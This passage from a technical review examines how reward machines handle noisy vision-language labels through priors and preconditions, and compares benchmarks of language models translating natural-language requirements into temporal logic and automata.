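Σ b(u) · P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L),

where the sum runs over all states u and all true labels L that would take the machine from u to u'. P(L | u) is the prior, and P(L̃ | L) is the probability that the labeller reports L̃ when L is true.

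The drawer's part of the robot task has three machine states: locked, unlocked and open (the accepting state). The distilled network's published precision and recall imply that it labels the drawer "open" about 97% of the time when the drawer is open and 25% of the time when it's closed. It labels the drawer "unlocked" 98% of the time when that is true and 0.5% of the time when it isn't.

The language model writes the prior by answering, for each machine state and proposition, whether the proposition is true on arrival in that state and whether a single action can change it. In the state where the drawer is locked, "unlocked" is false but can change, so it gets a small probability, 0.005 for the robot tasks. "Open" is false and can't change until the agent unlocks the drawer, so it gets a probability of 0.

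Now suppose the agent is certain that the drawer is locked, and the network wrongly reports {open}:

| True label | Prior | Probability of the report {open} | Product | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | 0.995 | 0.249 | 0.2475 | Locked |
| {unlocked} | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | Unlocked |
| Any label with "open" | 0 | – | 0 | Open |

Dividing by the total gives a belief of 0.9999 in the locked state, 0.0001 in the unlocked state and 0 in acceptance. An agent that trusted its labels and used a machine that only waits for "open" would have counted the task as finished.

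Without the precondition, "open" would have a prior of 0.005 in the first state. One false report would then raise the belief in acceptance to about 0.02, and four in a row to 0.60. With the precondition, four false reports leave the belief below one in a million.

This protection ends once the agent actually unlocks the drawer. After that, a false report of an open drawer has the same effect as it would without the precondition, and four in a row again give 0.60. As in Prob-IRM, repeated reports about an unchanged scene count as new evidence, so an agent waiting in front of a closed drawer that the network misclassifies as open can become convinced that it has succeeded.

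A prior of 0 is also risky if the description of the environment is wrong. If the drawer can in fact open while locked, even repeated correct reports will barely move the belief towards acceptance. Gemma's priors matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, but both followed the same description, so their agreement doesn't show that the description is right.

The prior can also use relations between propositions. In GeoGrid, every object has a colour and a shape. In a worked example by Parac and Ardon, the task is to reach something red. If the labeller reports red without a shape, the belief in acceptance rises only to about 0.06, whereas a report of red and circle together raises it to 0.84.

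### A progress signal that didn't always help

RM-VLM can add a second reward for progress towards the next transition. The vision-language model estimates how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and a program computes a shaping potential from these estimates and the values of the machine states.

Some agents performed worse in the end with this signal. Success fell from 0.87 to 0.80 when the robot had to put the cube in the drawer, and from 0.74 to 0.67 on a MiniWorld task. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence on their own. In GeoGrid, the signal could speed up early learning, but Parac and Ardon report that its noise could hurt final performance, as it did when the agent had to visit three triangles in order.

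On the two GeoGrid tasks used in the noise test, the signal gave no clear benefit. Parac and Ardon blame the way the program combines estimates. To score "red and circle", it takes the lower of the estimates for "red" and "circle". If the agent stands near a red triangle and a green circle, both estimates are high, so the agent seems close to a red circle even though the actual red circle may be on the other side of the grid.

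None of this contradicts the invariance proof, which concerns only the optimal policy. The simpler potential, based only on the machine state, did speed up learning. Its discount factor is 0.9 per machine transition, while the agent's is 0.99 per step, so the potential rises steeply enough for progress to earn a positive reward. Müller, Berg and Kudenko found that this condition matters for plans.

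RM-VLM takes its rule for combining estimates from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025). That paper leaves the discount factor out of the shaping formula because agents learned much better without it, but shaping is then no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### Other tests of translation

Li and colleagues also tested language models' reward machines on four GeoGrid tasks with the same names as those in RM-VLM. They ran GPT-4o and o3 five times on each task. All 20 of o3's machines were correct. GPT-4o was right on three tasks but failed all five times on the task with six objects, for which the correct machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of these five machines differed from a correct one by a single transition that changed the rewards. Gemma got this task right in all ten runs, but its prompt contained far more guidance, so the model alone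 may not explain the better result.

In most other tests, the language model writes formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, so an error in the formula becomes an error in the automaton.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and checked all 450 formulas by hand. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 aerospace requirements. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the model must use the propositions defined in a given context.

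The benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) contains only 43 formula templates. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, 2026) built a more varied test by generating 1,475 formulas, many of them deeply nested, and having language models paraphrase the English versions. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2026) asked language models to write automata directly, using both published exercises and new problems.

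| Source | What the models translated | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements | Six, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 63–83% |
| *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* | Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o | 44% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements with given propositions | GPT-4o | 8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Randomly generated formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
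| Bayat and colleagues | Robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Shelat and colleagues | Published automaton exercises | GPT-5.1, Grok-4.1, Gemini-2.5 | 84–90% |
| Shelat and colleagues | New automaton problems | The same | 21–59% |

All of these rates are below RM-VLM's 95%. The tests differ too much for a ranking, but they suggest that translation is harder when the automaton is large or the problem is new. Bayat and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the formula's automaton gets larger, and that this matters much more than the length of the English sentence. This fits RM-VLM's better results with several small machines than with one large one. Each of the three models that Shelat and colleagues tested did at least 30 percentage points worse on new problems than on published ones, and "visit these objects in this order" is a very familiar kind of task.

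Propositions also cause errors. With the sub-goal prompt, Gemma failed only when it had to use its own propositions. In the *NeuroNL2LTL* test, GPT-4o often wrote valid formulas with the wrong proposition names or with propositions it had made up.

Errors can also come from the wording of the task. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), accuracy was between 85% and 88% on sentences with one meaning and dropped sharply on ambiguous ones. After reviewing the paraphrases that every model had got wrong, Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points.

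The errors Newcomb and Ochoa found are less reassuring than RM-VLM's six malformed machines. They counted only 2 syntax errors, but 32 cases where the formula left out part of the requirement, 29 badly formulated propositions and 23 formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Only 17% of attempts were correct on the hardest requirement, which allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Models typically wrote that the override is permitted if neither condition holds, which doesn't forbid it when one of them does. An automaton built from such a formula would lack the failure transition.

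Over-permissive errors were also common among the automata. One problem in *Beyond Memorization* describes strings of at least two letters that end in "a". A model missed the length requirement, so its automaton would also accept the single letter "a". Shelat and colleagues observed that models often checked their automata only on strings that should be accepted. A reward machine checked this way could easily contain a false success. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) compared generated state machines with known correct ones and found that the most frequent faults were wrong outputs and missing transitions.

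Malformed output is the main problem in some notations. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on a language for specifying software systems, and at most 26.6% of the attempts were syntactically valid and only 8.6% were correct. A notation designed for the task can help. In *NILE* (2026), models translated descriptions of formal languages correctly 92% of the time into such a notation, and 80% of the time into regular expressions or grammars.

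Shelat and colleagues also tested whether models can repair their mistakes, as LARL-RM relies on them to do when it sends a counterexample back to the language model. They showed each model strings that its automaton wrongly accepted or rejected. This fixed 57–85% of the faulty automata for easy problems, 10–49% for medium ones and 31–53% for difficult ones. If an automaton was still wrong, they gave up to two more hints, the second of which disclosed the exact error. After all the hints, 39–54% of the faulty automata for difficult problems were still wrong.
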